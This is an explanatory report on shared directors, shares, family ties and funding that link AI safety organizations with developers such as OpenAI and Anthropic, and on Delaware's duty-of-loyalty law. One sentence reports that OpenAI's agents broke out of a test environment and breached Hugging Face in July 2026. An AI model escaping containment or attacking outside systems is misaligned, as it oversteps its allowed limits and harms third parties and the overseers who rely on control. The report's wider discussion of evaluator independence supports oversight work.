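# Interlocking Directorates Between AI Safety Organizations and Commercial AI Developers

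## What is an interlocking directorate, and why do AI safety organizations have ties to AI developers?

Two organizations have an interlocking directorate, or interlock, when the same person sits on both boards. Nearly 85 percent of the firms in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American listed companies, shared at least one director with another firm in the index in the early 2010s, according to *Interlocking Directorates, Competition, and Innovation*. In artificial intelligence, the links that draw attention are between developers and safety organizations, which many people would expect to stay separate. Developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train and sell advanced AI models. Safety organizations have the stated purpose of reducing the risks from AI. They include research nonprofits, grantmakers, groups that rate companies, and evaluators, which test a developer's models or review its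 safety practices.

American unease about shared directors goes back to the "money trust" inquiry of 1912 and 1913, which Congressman Arsène Pujo chaired. An exhibit in the House of Representatives' *Money Trust Investigation* lists 23 directorships that J. P. Morgan & Co. held in 13 banks and trust companies. The committee's final report, *Report of the Committee Appointed Pursuant to House Resolutions 429 and 504* (1913), counts 341 directorships in 112 corporations for Morgan and four other banks together. The committee thought it unfair to stockholders and depositors for a director to try to "serve two masters". According to DocsTeach, the US National Archives' teaching site, Congress responded with the Clayton Act, an antitrust law.

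Pujo's committee worried that two banks with the same director may stop competing. Most legal writing on interlocking directorates, including Thépot's *Interlocking Directorates in Europe*, still centres on that worry. A safety organization seldom competes with a developer for customers. It evaluates the developer, so a safety organization that shares a director with a developer is more like an auditor who also sits on the client's board. This comparison widens the subject beyond board seats, because much smaller ties, such as a block of shares or a spouse's job, can also bias an auditor's judgment.

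### Direct, indirect and weaker ties

A direct interlock takes one person. An indirect interlock takes two people and a third board on which they meet.

- Direct: safety organization's board ↔ Person A ↔ developer's board
- Indirect: safety organization's board ↔ Person A ↔ third board ↔ Person B ↔ developer's board

In the indirect case, neither person has any say at the other's organization, but they meet regularly and can talk. Thépot notes that competitors can exchange information more discreetly this way than through a director they openly share.

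The term "interlock" covers only board members, but many ties between organizations don't involve a board seat. An adviser has access or influence but no vote on the board. A board observer may attend meetings and receive board papers but can't vote either. A funder pays for an organization's work, and a shareholder owns part of a company. A relative of any of these people may share in the benefits without holding any position.

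A tie can involve voting power, information and money. The table ranks the ties roughly by voting power, then by access to information. Contracts differ, so it describes the usual case.

| Tie | Votes | Information | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director on both boards | High: a vote on each board | High: both sets of board papers | Varies: unpaid, fees or shares |
| Shareholder | Low to high: elects directors, according to the size of the stake | Low, unless the stake is large | High: gains and loses with the company |
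| Board observer | None | High: most board papers | Varies: often represents an investor |
| Adviser | None | Medium: what the organization chooses to share | Varies: unpaid, fees or shares |
| Funder | None, unless a seat comes with the grant | Medium: reports and conversations | High: the recipient depends on it |
| Directors who meet on a third board | None at the other's organization | Low to medium: conversation | Usually low |
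| Relative | None | Low to medium: conversation at home | High, if the household owns shares |

Ranking the ties by the money column changes their order. An unpaid director with a vote on both boards may have no financial stake in a decision, while the husband of an engineer who owns many of a developer's shares has a large one. For this reason, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) endorses a rule that would bar evaluators from assessing any company in which they or an immediate relative directly own shares.

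An unpaid director may well be disinterested, meaning they have no personal stake in the decision at hand, without being independent. Independence requires freedom from every tie that would sway the director's judgment, and friendship or loyalty to former colleagues can sway it even when no money is involved.

### What a board does, and for whom

A board of directors hires and fires an organization's senior managers, approves budgets and pay, and decides the largest questions, such as whether to sell the company, but it does not run daily operations. According to Fan and Nguyen's *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025), the board of a venture-backed startup usually answers to the stockholders, and a few investors often hold most of the votes. Directors also have access to information that outsiders cannot see. Thépot lists strategy, accounts, commercial information, and the appointment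 and pay of executives.

The influence of a director's vote depends on who else has power. OpenAI's board had the legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so on November 17, 2023. By Fan and Nguyen's account, nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman had returned and most of the directors had left the board.

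A nonprofit's board has much the same tasks as a company's, but it has no shareholders to answer to. Nobody may take the nonprofit's surplus as profit, and its directors owe their loyalty to its mission. In the United States, many nonprofit boards also choose their own successors, and the main outside enforcer is the state attorney general, who has many other duties. Conflicts on a nonprofit board are therefore harder to correct from outside, since the public that a safety nonprofit means to protect has no vote on its directors, while a company's shareholders can try to vote out a director they distrust.

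A public benefit corporation, or PBC, falls between a nonprofit and a conventional company. It is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. It can pay dividends to its owners, and the law does not specify how much weight the public purpose should get. Anthropic is a PBC, and so is the company through which OpenAI does business. If someone sits on the boards of a safety nonprofit and a PBC, the two missions may be worded almost alike but can still conflict, for instance when a delay that the nonprofit would welcome would make the company lose its lead.

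### Why the ties arise in AI

These ties exist partly because qualified people are scarce. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' own staff. They cite Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, who describe "much cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups and warn that people who share friends and a school of thought about AI risk may also share blind spots.

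Bankers offered the same excuse in 1913, when they told Pujo's committee that without shared directors there would not be enough competent men to fill the boards. The committee pointed to the Continental & Commercial National Bank of Chicago, whose president refused to be a director or stockholder of any corporation that dealt with the bank. It still had the second-largest deposits in the country. The committee added that boards were too big, some with 24 or 40 members. This reply applies only partly to AI, where scarcity seems a fair explanation for shared staff but a weaker one for shared directors. A safety nonprofit needs perhaps five or ten directors, and it can look for them among lawyers, accountants or public health officials. An evaluator needs engineers who understand the newest models, and most of those engineers learned the work at a developer or alongside people who did.

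Safety organizations that evaluate AI models can have ties to developers even when they share no directors, because they need access to the models, and developers decide who gets it and in what form. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and defines an evaluation as independent if evaluators can use their own judgment and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. Current practice often falls short of that. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually grant deep access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Several of the report's authors work for evaluators, so they know these contracts first-hand but also have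 an interest in better terms.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators in their labs with privileges like those of employees. This gives the evaluators a better view but also ties them more closely to the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that contracts specify access rights in advance, so that a developer cannot narrow them once a review has begun, and warns that too much developer control over access, notes or records could undermine the assessment. Adan and colleagues draw on Meredith Whittaker's argument that researchers who rely on the industry's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access, even when nobody censors them.

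Critics most often raise financial ties. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) maps the connections around the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organizations that promotes independent evaluation. Many of them, he writes, grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. In the pattern he describes, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all of them. Such a pattern could have arisen innocently, since people who expected early on that AI would be powerful had reason both to fund safety research and to buy shares, and few others were doing either. Bak-Coleman shows who paid whom, but not that any evaluator changed a finding.

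The United Nations has faced the same complaint. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that a supposedly independent UN panel on AI had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside organizations to investigate, including Redwood Research, a nonprofit with a grant of about $36.6 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). Coefficient's money has come overwhelmingly from a Facebook fortune, but the next wave of donations may come from AI shares. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at roughly $370 billion.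 Paying out 10 percent a year would yield about $37 billion annually. TNW worries that a fall in AI share prices would then cut the budget for scrutinizing AI. A subtler problem is that grantees would be examining the companies whose value funds their salaries.

Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, defends philanthropy's role. He told the news site Semafor that governments move slowly, that the official AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States have struggled to keep staff, and that "you don't necessarily want [the labs] regulating themselves". That is a decent argument for having donors pay for oversight while regulators catch up, but it doesn't settle whether those donors should also own shares in the companies under examination.

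Lastly, some people take a board seat specifically to influence what a company does. Investors do this routinely. Fan and Nguyen explain that investing in a startup is risky, and that a board seat lets an investor reduce the risk by influencing the company's direction. A safety funder can likewise seek a seat to reduce the risks from AI, as one grantmaker did when it gained a seat on OpenAI's board in 2017.

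### What a shared seat might carry

Supporters of shared directors expect them to bring safety concerns into the company. A director sees plans for a new model months before its release, which is when an outside critic usually learns of it. A director who knows the research on how models fail may recognize a danger that managers have missed or dismissed, and can raise it at a board meeting, where the managers have to answer. Thépot, writing about ordinary companies, grants that a director from a rival firm brings expertise and experience that may improve a board's decisions. Brundage and colleagues stress that many safety-relevant details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. However, the safety-minded director has only one vote among several. They must also keep the company's secrets, so their own organization may learn nothing from the seat.

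Critics expect the developer to influence the safety organization, rather than the reverse. Suppose the safety organization is about to publish a harsh report on the developer. The shared director has friends at the developer, a seat they would like to keep, and perhaps shares, so they have reasons to ask for a milder summary or another month of checking. Each request may sound sensible. Thépot writes that, among ordinary companies, directors may steer one board's decisions in favour of another company they serve, and that the social ties formed in board meetings can discourage aggressive moves against a rival. The director need not be acting in bad faith. Kalkar and colleagues cite research on forensic experts suggesting that bias can unconsciously affect what a specialist notices and which evidence they pursue.

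Bak-Coleman adds that oversight must be credible as well as honest. He uses a test from the evaluator METR: whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of a conflict would have materially less trust in the assessment. He then imagines a charity backed by oil investors paying the group that monitors BP and Shell. Most readers would trust that group less, and they would be right to want more information. But a tie is evidence of a conflict, not of misconduct, because an organization can fail this test without having altered its findings.

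A shared director can bring safety concerns to the developer and also bring the developer's interests to the safety organization. The first effect should change the developer's decisions, for example by delaying a release or adding a test it would otherwise have skipped. If the developer's interests influence the safety organization, its ratings should be gentler or it should leave some questions unasked. Both effects are hard to detect because board minutes are confidential and a softened report on a dangerous model can read much like an accurate report on a safe one.

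## Which safety organizations and developers have shared directors, advisers or funders?

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gained a seat on OpenAI's board in 2017. It funds a large share of AI safety research. One of its senior staff has also been a director of Anthropic, and one of its co-founders is married to Anthropic's president. The other well-documented ties are those of Jaan Tallinn, an investor who owns part of Anthropic and helps govern organizations that criticize it.

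### Open Philanthropy's seats at OpenAI and Anthropic

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, in three yearly payments of $10 million. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with a broader proposal, under which Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance there with one other director. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and expected to argue for more research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), for analysis of future policy problems and for good basic research.

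In Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, the board seat mattered more than the money. Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any organization that worked only on the risks. That belief gave it good reason to want a vote at OpenAI, even if that made it somewhat less neutral.

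The announcement ends by disclosing that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Earlier in the announcement, Open Philanthropy explains that it chose OpenAI and DeepMind as the two leading candidates for a partnership largely on the views of its technical advisers, but it doesn't name the advisers it consulted. If Amodei or Christiano was among them, at least one OpenAI employee helped persuade a funder to back OpenAI. An outsider would want to know who gave the advice, even though it may have been good and OpenAI did become about as important as Open Philanthropy expected.

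Few grantmakers would have published that much about their director's household. In August 2017, Open Philanthropy generally stopped including such disclosures in its public grant write-ups and removed most of the older ones from its website.

Karnofsky remained a director of OpenAI until 2021, according to *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband to work on the company’s AI* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025). The Amodeis had left OpenAI in late 2020 to found Anthropic, partly because they thought OpenAI was becoming too commercial. So Karnofsky appears to have sat on OpenAI's board for a time while his partner, Daniela Amodei, was setting up a competitor. That is a conflict of interest, though nothing in these accounts suggests he misused the position.

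Luke Muehlhauser, who leads grantmaking on AI governance and policy at Open Philanthropy, according to the organization, sat on Anthropic's board. When Anthropic announced a new director, Jay Kreps, it said Muehlhauser had decided to step down to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy. Plushcap (2024), an index of company blogs, dates the announcement to May 29, 2024. Anthropic did not say when he had joined, so the length of his service is unclear. While he served, a senior grantmaker at a safety funder had a vote on the board of a company that AI policy would directly affect.

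Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy's staff in 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank whose president, Tino Cuéllar, later became an Anthropic trustee. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky wrote that he was no longer doing much grantmaking and did not want anyone to think he still decided on grants, particularly because his wife was the president of a major AI company. He kept his seat on Open Philanthropy's board for the time being.

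One reader replied that the conflict looked worse in policy work than in grantmaking. The reader guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people with the most to lose financially from a pause in AI development, and asked whether he would sell the shares. Karnofsky answered that the decision was his wife's, that the shares carried important voting rights, and that selling them would make little difference because he could "still not claim impartiality when married to the President of a company". He also said that the policies he favoured would, if anything, lower the value of the shares.

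He is right that selling would not make him independent, but it would bring him closer to being disinterested, and the stake is now very large. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* cites a Forbes estimate that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders holds about 1.8 percent of the company. At the February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, that comes to nearly $7 billion. All seven have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which reduces the private gain but leaves the household with a say over where billions of dollars go.

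Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. The company had not announced the hire, but confirmed it to Mathews and Goldman after he updated his LinkedIn profile. He works on the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing the risks of powerful models. According to Transformer, he led development of the version published in February 2026, which recommends that leading developers commission independent bodies to review their safety claims. Those bodies must have no financial interest in Anthropic.

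Karnofsky himself has pointed out a difficulty with this, which is that many Anthropic employees belong socially to the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" to the nonprofits best placed to do the reviewing. A nonprofit that receives cash from an Anthropic employee owns no Anthropic shares, so it would presumably pass the test even if its budget depends on people who own many of them.

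### What remains of those ties

Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists two boards with five members between them, and Karnofsky is on neither. It does not give the date of his departure, so it is unclear whether he was ever a director of Coefficient and an employee of Anthropic at the same time. None of the five members is among the seven directors Anthropic listed when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, so the two organizations have no direct interlock on these lists.

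Coefficient Giving and Anthropic still have weaker ties. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz sits on Coefficient's board and, with his wife Cari Tuna, is one of its main funders, according to Coefficient Giving's *Dustin Moskovitz*. He also invested in Anthropic's first big funding round (Anthropic, 2021). Joe Carlsmith, who had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019, left in late 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models, as he described in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

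Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, denies that these ties amount to control. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he said to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. As evidence, Berger could cite the OpenAI Foundation's hiring of his colleague Jacob Trefethen to run its work on preventing and treating disease. He is also right about the past, since most of the $7 billion that Coefficient has given away came from Moskovitz and Tuna. His denial may be harder to maintain in future. Smith calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new AI fortunes.

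Ties to one developer can also matter when a safety organization examines another. Redwood Research, the Coefficient grantee that helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, sent its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, to OpenAI's premises for six days with two researchers from the evaluator METR, according to The Next Web. An early investor in OpenAI's main rival helps govern Redwood's largest known backer. An OpenAI executive might worry that this tie would make the investigators too harsh, while a critic of OpenAI might worry that investigators the company picked would be too gentle. These biases may not cancel out, and readers of the findings should know about both.

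### Jaan Tallinn and the groups that judge Anthropic

Tallinn made his fortune from Skype and has put more than $100 million into over 100 startups. He told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care" (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*). He was an early backer and director of DeepMind, before Google bought it. In May 2021 he led Anthropic's $124 million funding round. He liked the company's focus on safety but feared that another competitor would speed up the race.

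Tallinn, Anthropic's lead investor, argued for giving a board seat to Muehlhauser, a grantmaker, instead of taking one himself, because he wanted a director who shared his worries. Muehlhauser was on the board at least partly because of that recommendation. This is one of the clearest examples of an investor using a board seat to promote safety rather than profit.

By 2023, Tallinn thought that his strategy of investing in AI companies to steer them had failed. His stake has meanwhile grown to about $18 billion, according to *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years* (Faisal, 2026).

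Jaan Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI and grades developers on safety, and he sits on its board. The Institute's biography page, *Jaan Tallinn*, lists him as a board member of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit. The page mentions DeepMind and two of his investment firms but not Anthropic, although Anthropic announced his stake in 2021. Someone checking the Institute's directors for conflicts of interest would not find the most important one on that page.

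*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, describes Tallinn as the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates Anthropic and eleven other AI companies on 65 criteria. It says that he is an observer on Anthropic's board and that an Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI, including on how it calculates its ratings. According to the essay, SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, but still ranks it first.

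The essay counts three downgrades, but the three scores it gives show only two. It also puts Coefficient's giving across all causes at about $336 million, a small fraction of the $7 billion that Smith reports. Because of these discrepancies, the table below leaves out SaferAI and the observer's seat.

If the scores are right, they count against the simplest suspicion, that a rating group would protect its funder's investment. Other evidence also counts against it. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute organized an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI research, and Tallinn told Semafor he was disappointed when Anthropic and other developers he had funded did not sign. On the BBC in December 2026, he called for a pause in training new models, which would presumably cost him a lot of money.

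*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Nobel and Turing prize winners signed the MisAnthropic Statement, which attacked Anthropic's safety record, in November 2026, shortly before the company's planned stock market listing. The article carries the logo of the Center for AI Safety, which suggests that the Center was behind the statement. If so, an organization with a major Anthropic shareholder on its board tried to warn the public about Anthropic just before the listing.

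A subtler bias is still possible, because Anthropic markets itself as the careful developer and its shareholders can gain from a ranking that puts it first, even when every company scores badly. Tallinn told Semafor that Anthropic was "way more safety conscious" than any other lab he had seen. He may be right, and SaferAI's ranking may be accurate, but a rater who shares Anthropic's view of which risks matter most would tend to put it first whether or not anyone had a financial stake. One way to check is to compare SaferAI's order of companies with one from raters who have no ties to Anthropic and who chose their own criteria. Comparing the scores alone would reveal less, because a rater can give every company low scores and still favour one of them.

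### Zico Kolter and Gray Swan

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model. He also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses.

Kolter is a director of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, he can observe the board of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business, but is not a director of it. Grantable, which compiles tax filings by American nonprofits, lists him at five hours a week in the 2024 filing and gives no figure for his pay.

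Someone who knows how attackers get past a model's safeguards is well qualified to chair such a committee. But a testing company's natural customers are developers, which could create a conflict of interest. If OpenAI bought tests from Gray Swan, Kolter would be overseeing one of his own company's customers. If a competitor bought them, Gray Swan could learn about weaknesses in the competitor's models while its co-founder helped to govern OpenAI.

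Kolter could avoid a conflict over hiring Gray Swan by staying out of that decision. It would be harder for him to stay out of deciding whether a model Gray Swan had tested was safe to release, since such decisions are the committee's main job. The size of the conflict depends on who Gray Swan's customers are, what they pay, and how much of the company Kolter owns. None of this implies that he has favoured Gray Swan or been lenient with OpenAI.

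### Fellowships, donations and a UN panel

Some organizations are connected even though no one holds a post at both. The Constellation Institute, a nonprofit with a research centre in Berkeley, California, works to make advanced AI safe. Its research team supports the Anthropic Fellows Program, the OpenAI Fellowship and a fellowship called Astra. This support helps new researchers get started and puts them in contact with people who build the models. It also means that Constellation runs part of two developers' training and recruitment, and would have something to lose from a dispute with either. Its interim chief executive, Nicole Ross, previously worked at Coefficient Giving.

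Donations from developers' employees are harder to trace. METR told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies and their executives, while Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts funding from large developers. Transformer found no published policy on gifts from developers' staff at the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Muehlhauser once directed. Without a published policy, outsiders cannot tell which gifts an organization would refuse, but the lack of one does not show that it has accepted any.

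Critics also suspect that donors' ties affect which groups are denied funding. Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch of PauseAI, a campaign to halt AI development, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organization "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The accusation is difficult to test because grantmakers turn down most applicants, and a funder with no stake in Anthropic might also dislike street protests or doubt that a pause could work. Coefficient's rejected applications would provide stronger evidence if they showed that it turned down proposals to restrain developers more often than others of similar quality.

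Intergovernmental bodies have faced the complaint about donors too. According to the headline of Ahmed's September 2026 report in Byline Times, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest on its AI panel. The public also needs to know which panel members have which ties, and which of the panel's judgments those ties could affect.

### The confirmed ties

The table includes only ties that one of the organizations or a major news outlet has confirmed. "Ended" refers to the tie, not the person's career.

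| Person or body | Safety role | Developer role | Kind of tie | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | Executive director, Open Philanthropy | Director, OpenAI | Board seat that came with a grant | Ended: 2017–2021 | Open Philanthropy; Mathews and Goldman |
| Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano | Technical advisers, Open Philanthropy | Researchers, OpenAI | Advisory | Ended: disclosed in 2017 | Open Philanthropy |
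| Luke Muehlhauser | Grantmaker, Open Philanthropy | Director, Anthropic | Board seat | Ended: May 2024 | Anthropic |
| Holden Karnofsky | Co-founder, Open Philanthropy; no longer on its successor's boards | Employee, Anthropic; married to its president | Employment and family | Current: employee since January 2025 | Mathews and Goldman; Coefficient Giving |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Board member and main funder, Coefficient Giving | Investor in Anthropic, 2021 | Shares | Safety role current; present holding unclear | Coefficient Giving; Anthropic |
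| Jaan Tallinn | Director, Future of Life Institute and Center for AI Safety | Lead investor in Anthropic, 2021 | Shares | Current | Future of Life Institute; Anthropic |
| Jaan Tallinn | Co-founder, Future of Life Institute | Director, DeepMind | Board seat | Ended | Future of Life Institute; Semafor |
| Constellation Institute | Research nonprofit | Supports Anthropic's and OpenAI's fellowships | Joint programmes | Current | Constellation Institute |

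All three board seats at developers have ended, and the current ties consist of shares, jobs, a marriage and joint programmes. Some of the old seats may not have been interlocks in the strict sense. For example, Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board but was a staff member at Open Philanthropy. A register limited to shared directors would therefore omit nearly all the current ties in the table.

### What the public record leaves out

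Some of the missing ties would be hard for outsiders to find. Private companies rarely publish full lists of their shareholders, and American charities generally do not have to name their donors in public tax filings. Organizations choose whether to list their advisers on their websites. A list of directors like Anthropic's would not include board observers.

Nobody seems to have counted these ties across the whole field. Fan and Nguyen diagram the investments that venture capital firms and large technology companies have made in AI startups, but they leave out safety organizations. Bak-Coleman's map covers safety organizations, but only those around one forum of twelve evaluators. Neither gives a figure comparable to the 85 percent of S&P 1500 firms that shared a director, so it is impossible to say whether AI safety has more of these ties than ordinary business or is only watched more closely.

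Even the journalists have ties. Transformer, which reported on the donations, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its own primary funder.

Any list built from public sources also makes the most open organizations look the most conflicted, because a funder that had the same ties but didn't disclose them would not appear in the table. Outsiders know about the shared house and the 2017 engagement because Open Philanthropy published them, and they know Karnofsky's reasons for not promising to sell the shares because he answered a question on a public forum.

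## What does the duty of loyalty demand of someone who serves both?

A director owes their organization a duty of loyalty, which means acting in its interest rather than their own or anyone else's. Someone who sits on the boards of both a safety organization and a developer owes this duty in full to each. American judges developed most of the duty case by case. According to Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors*, a law-school text, state corporation laws contain very little on how directors must behave, with the possible exception of Delaware's section on deals involving a conflict of interest. Delaware's cases matter most here because Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware corporations, and courts in other states often follow Delaware's decisions.

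### What loyalty forbids and requires

Most obviously, directors may not profit from dealings with their organization at its expense. If a director of an evaluator owned a cloud-computing firm, they would break the duty by getting the evaluator to overpay to rent that firm's computers.

Directors also may not take for themselves an opportunity that belongs to the organization. In the 1930s, Charles Guth, the president of the candy company Loft, used Loft's money and staff to acquire the Pepsi-Cola business for himself. In *Guth v. Loft* (1939), the Delaware Supreme Court made him hand it over to Loft and described the duty as "undivided and unselfish loyalty". An evaluator's director would do something similar by steering a developer's testing contract to their own consulting firm.

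Confidential information belongs to the organization too. Dearlove and Barrett (2011), in *What To Do About Informational Conflicts Involving Designated Directors*, trace Delaware's rule to a 1949 case, *Brophy v. Cities Service*. A director may not use what they learn in the role to compete with the organization or injure it, unless the information is already general knowledge, and may not pass its secrets to outsiders. A developer's director who told a rating group about flaws in an unreleased model would probably break this rule, even if they only wanted to warn people.

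Lastly, directors have what Delaware judges have called an "unremitting obligation to deal candidly with their fellow directors". When a board is considering a deal, a director who knows a material fact about it must disclose that fact, wherever they learned it. But directors need not disclose everything they know, or confidential information about issues that are not before the board, and this limit matters for people with two roles.

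A Delaware corporation can give up particular business opportunities in advance so that a director with other interests may pursue those opportunities, but it cannot excuse its directors from the duty of loyalty as a whole.

### Personal gain and divided duties

A director has a conflict of interest when their own gain is at odds with their duty, and a conflict of duties when they owe loyalty to two organizations that need different things. In the second case, the director may gain nothing either way. Goldfarb (2011), in *Dual Loyalties on Non-Profit Boards*, complains that people usually lump the two together, and argues that different law should apply to each.

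The usual remedies work much better against conflicts of interest than against conflicts of duty. A director who owns shares in a developer can sell them, or disclose them so that colleagues discount the director's opinion. A director who owes duties to both organizations has nothing to sell, and if the conflict concerns a secret, telling colleagues about the conflict may itself breach a duty.

Holden Karnofsky had both kinds of conflict on OpenAI's board because he headed a funder with its own aims and was engaged to a researcher's sister. Neither tie shows that he put anyone else's interests ahead of OpenAI's.

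Delaware's courts do not let a director favour whoever put them on the board. In *Phillips v. Insituform* (1987), the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, refused to recognize any special duty to the shareholders who elected a particular director. Canadian law similarly requires a nominee to put the company's interests above those of the shareholder who nominated them, according to the law firm Davies' guide *Governance Insights 2025* (2025). A safety funder that obtains a board seat may therefore get a director who shares its worries, but it has no legal claim on that director's vote.

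The director may sometimes report back to the funder. In *Kortum v. Webasto Sunroofs* (2000), two companies each owned half of a joint venture, and one of them had named Kortum to the venture's board. The venture wanted him to promise not to share its records with the company that had named him. The court refused to impose that condition because Kortum owed duties to both organizations, the two owners had a history of sharing information openly, and there was too little proof that his company meant to compete with the venture. The court added that the venture could restrict what it shared if that company turned out to be a competitor.

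A safety funder that owns no shares in a developer, and may want to publish criticism of it, is in a much weaker position than Kortum's company. Dearlove and Barrett found the boundary "far from clear" even for ordinary investors. They recommend that, before anyone joins the board, the parties sign a contract specifying what the director may pass on.

The law is less strict about argument. Dearlove and Barrett report that several commentators think a director may openly argue for the view of whoever nominated them, provided the other directors know about the connection and the director is trying to show that the organization would benefit too. On this view, a director from a safety group could urge a developer to delay a release. But full disclosure might have to include the group's own plans, which the group may not want the developer to know.

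### Two boards and one secret study

The leading case on shared directors is *Weinberger v. UOP, Inc.*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1983. Signal, a conglomerate, owned 50.5 percent of UOP, an industrial company, and wanted to buy the rest. According to Justice Moore's opinion, Signal had chosen six of UOP's thirteen directors, five of whom were directors or employees of Signal. Charles Arledge and Andrew Chitiea, who served on both boards, studied the purchase for Signal and concluded that the remaining shares would be a good investment at any price up to $24 a share.

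Arledge and Chitiea used UOP's information for the study, and UOP's other directors never saw the study. Signal paid $21 a share. The $3 difference came to about $17 million for UOP's minority shareholders, who had voted for the deal without knowing that Signal could afford to pay more.

Signal's people on the UOP board abstained from the final vote but had taken some part in the earlier discussions. The court found that abstaining so late did not cure the conflict. It held that a person with two directorships owes each company the same loyalty as a person with one, and that Delaware had no "safe harbor" for divided loyalties. The court suggested that UOP could have done better by appointing a committee of outside directors to bargain with Signal.

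Arledge and Chitiea served Signal well but failed UOP, because the facts that made them useful to Signal were the facts UOP most needed. A director shared by an evaluator and a developer could be in the same position even without gaining financially, since the developer wants a favourable report and the evaluator needs to know about every flaw. The comparison is imperfect, because Signal controlled UOP and the loss was easy to measure in dollars, whereas nobody could put a dollar figure on an omission from a safety report.

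### When approval protects a deal

Forty-two years later, Delaware's legislature created safe harbors by rewriting section 144 of the state's corporation law (Delaware General Assembly, *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code*, 2025). The old section kept a contract from being void merely because a director had an interest in it. The new one also stops courts from awarding damages or other remedies against directors because of the conflict, if the deal meets certain conditions. Micheletti, Parker and Rosenello write in *New Day, New Rules* (2026) that the legislature wanted more predictability and less litigation.

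Section 144 covers deals between a corporation and any organization where one of its directors is also a director, even if that director has no money at stake. A developer that hired an evaluator with a shared director would come under it. Under the current text in the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, any one of three things protects the directors when the deal involves no controlling shareholder:

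- Directors without a conflict approve the deal in good faith and without gross negligence, knowing the material facts about it and about their colleague's other role.
- Shareholders without a conflict approve it in an informed vote, free of coercion.
- The deal is fair to the corporation and its shareholders.

If most of the board has a conflict, the approval must come from a committee of at least two directors who have none. A buyout like Signal's needs both a committee's approval and a vote of the minority shareholders, unless it is fair.

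Under the statute, a director is "disinterested" only if they have no material interest in the deal and no material relationship with anyone who has one. The relationship can be familial, financial, professional or of some other kind, if it would reasonably be expected to impair the director's objectivity, so a close friendship could count.

Suppose a developer has seven directors, one of whom also sits on the evaluator's board. That director discloses the overlap, and the other six approve a testing contract with the evaluator. The developer's directors are now safe from a lawsuit over the conflict. But the six were judging whether the contract suited the developer, and a lenient evaluator might suit it very well. Readers of the evaluator's findings therefore can't infer from the vote how thoroughly the evaluator tested.

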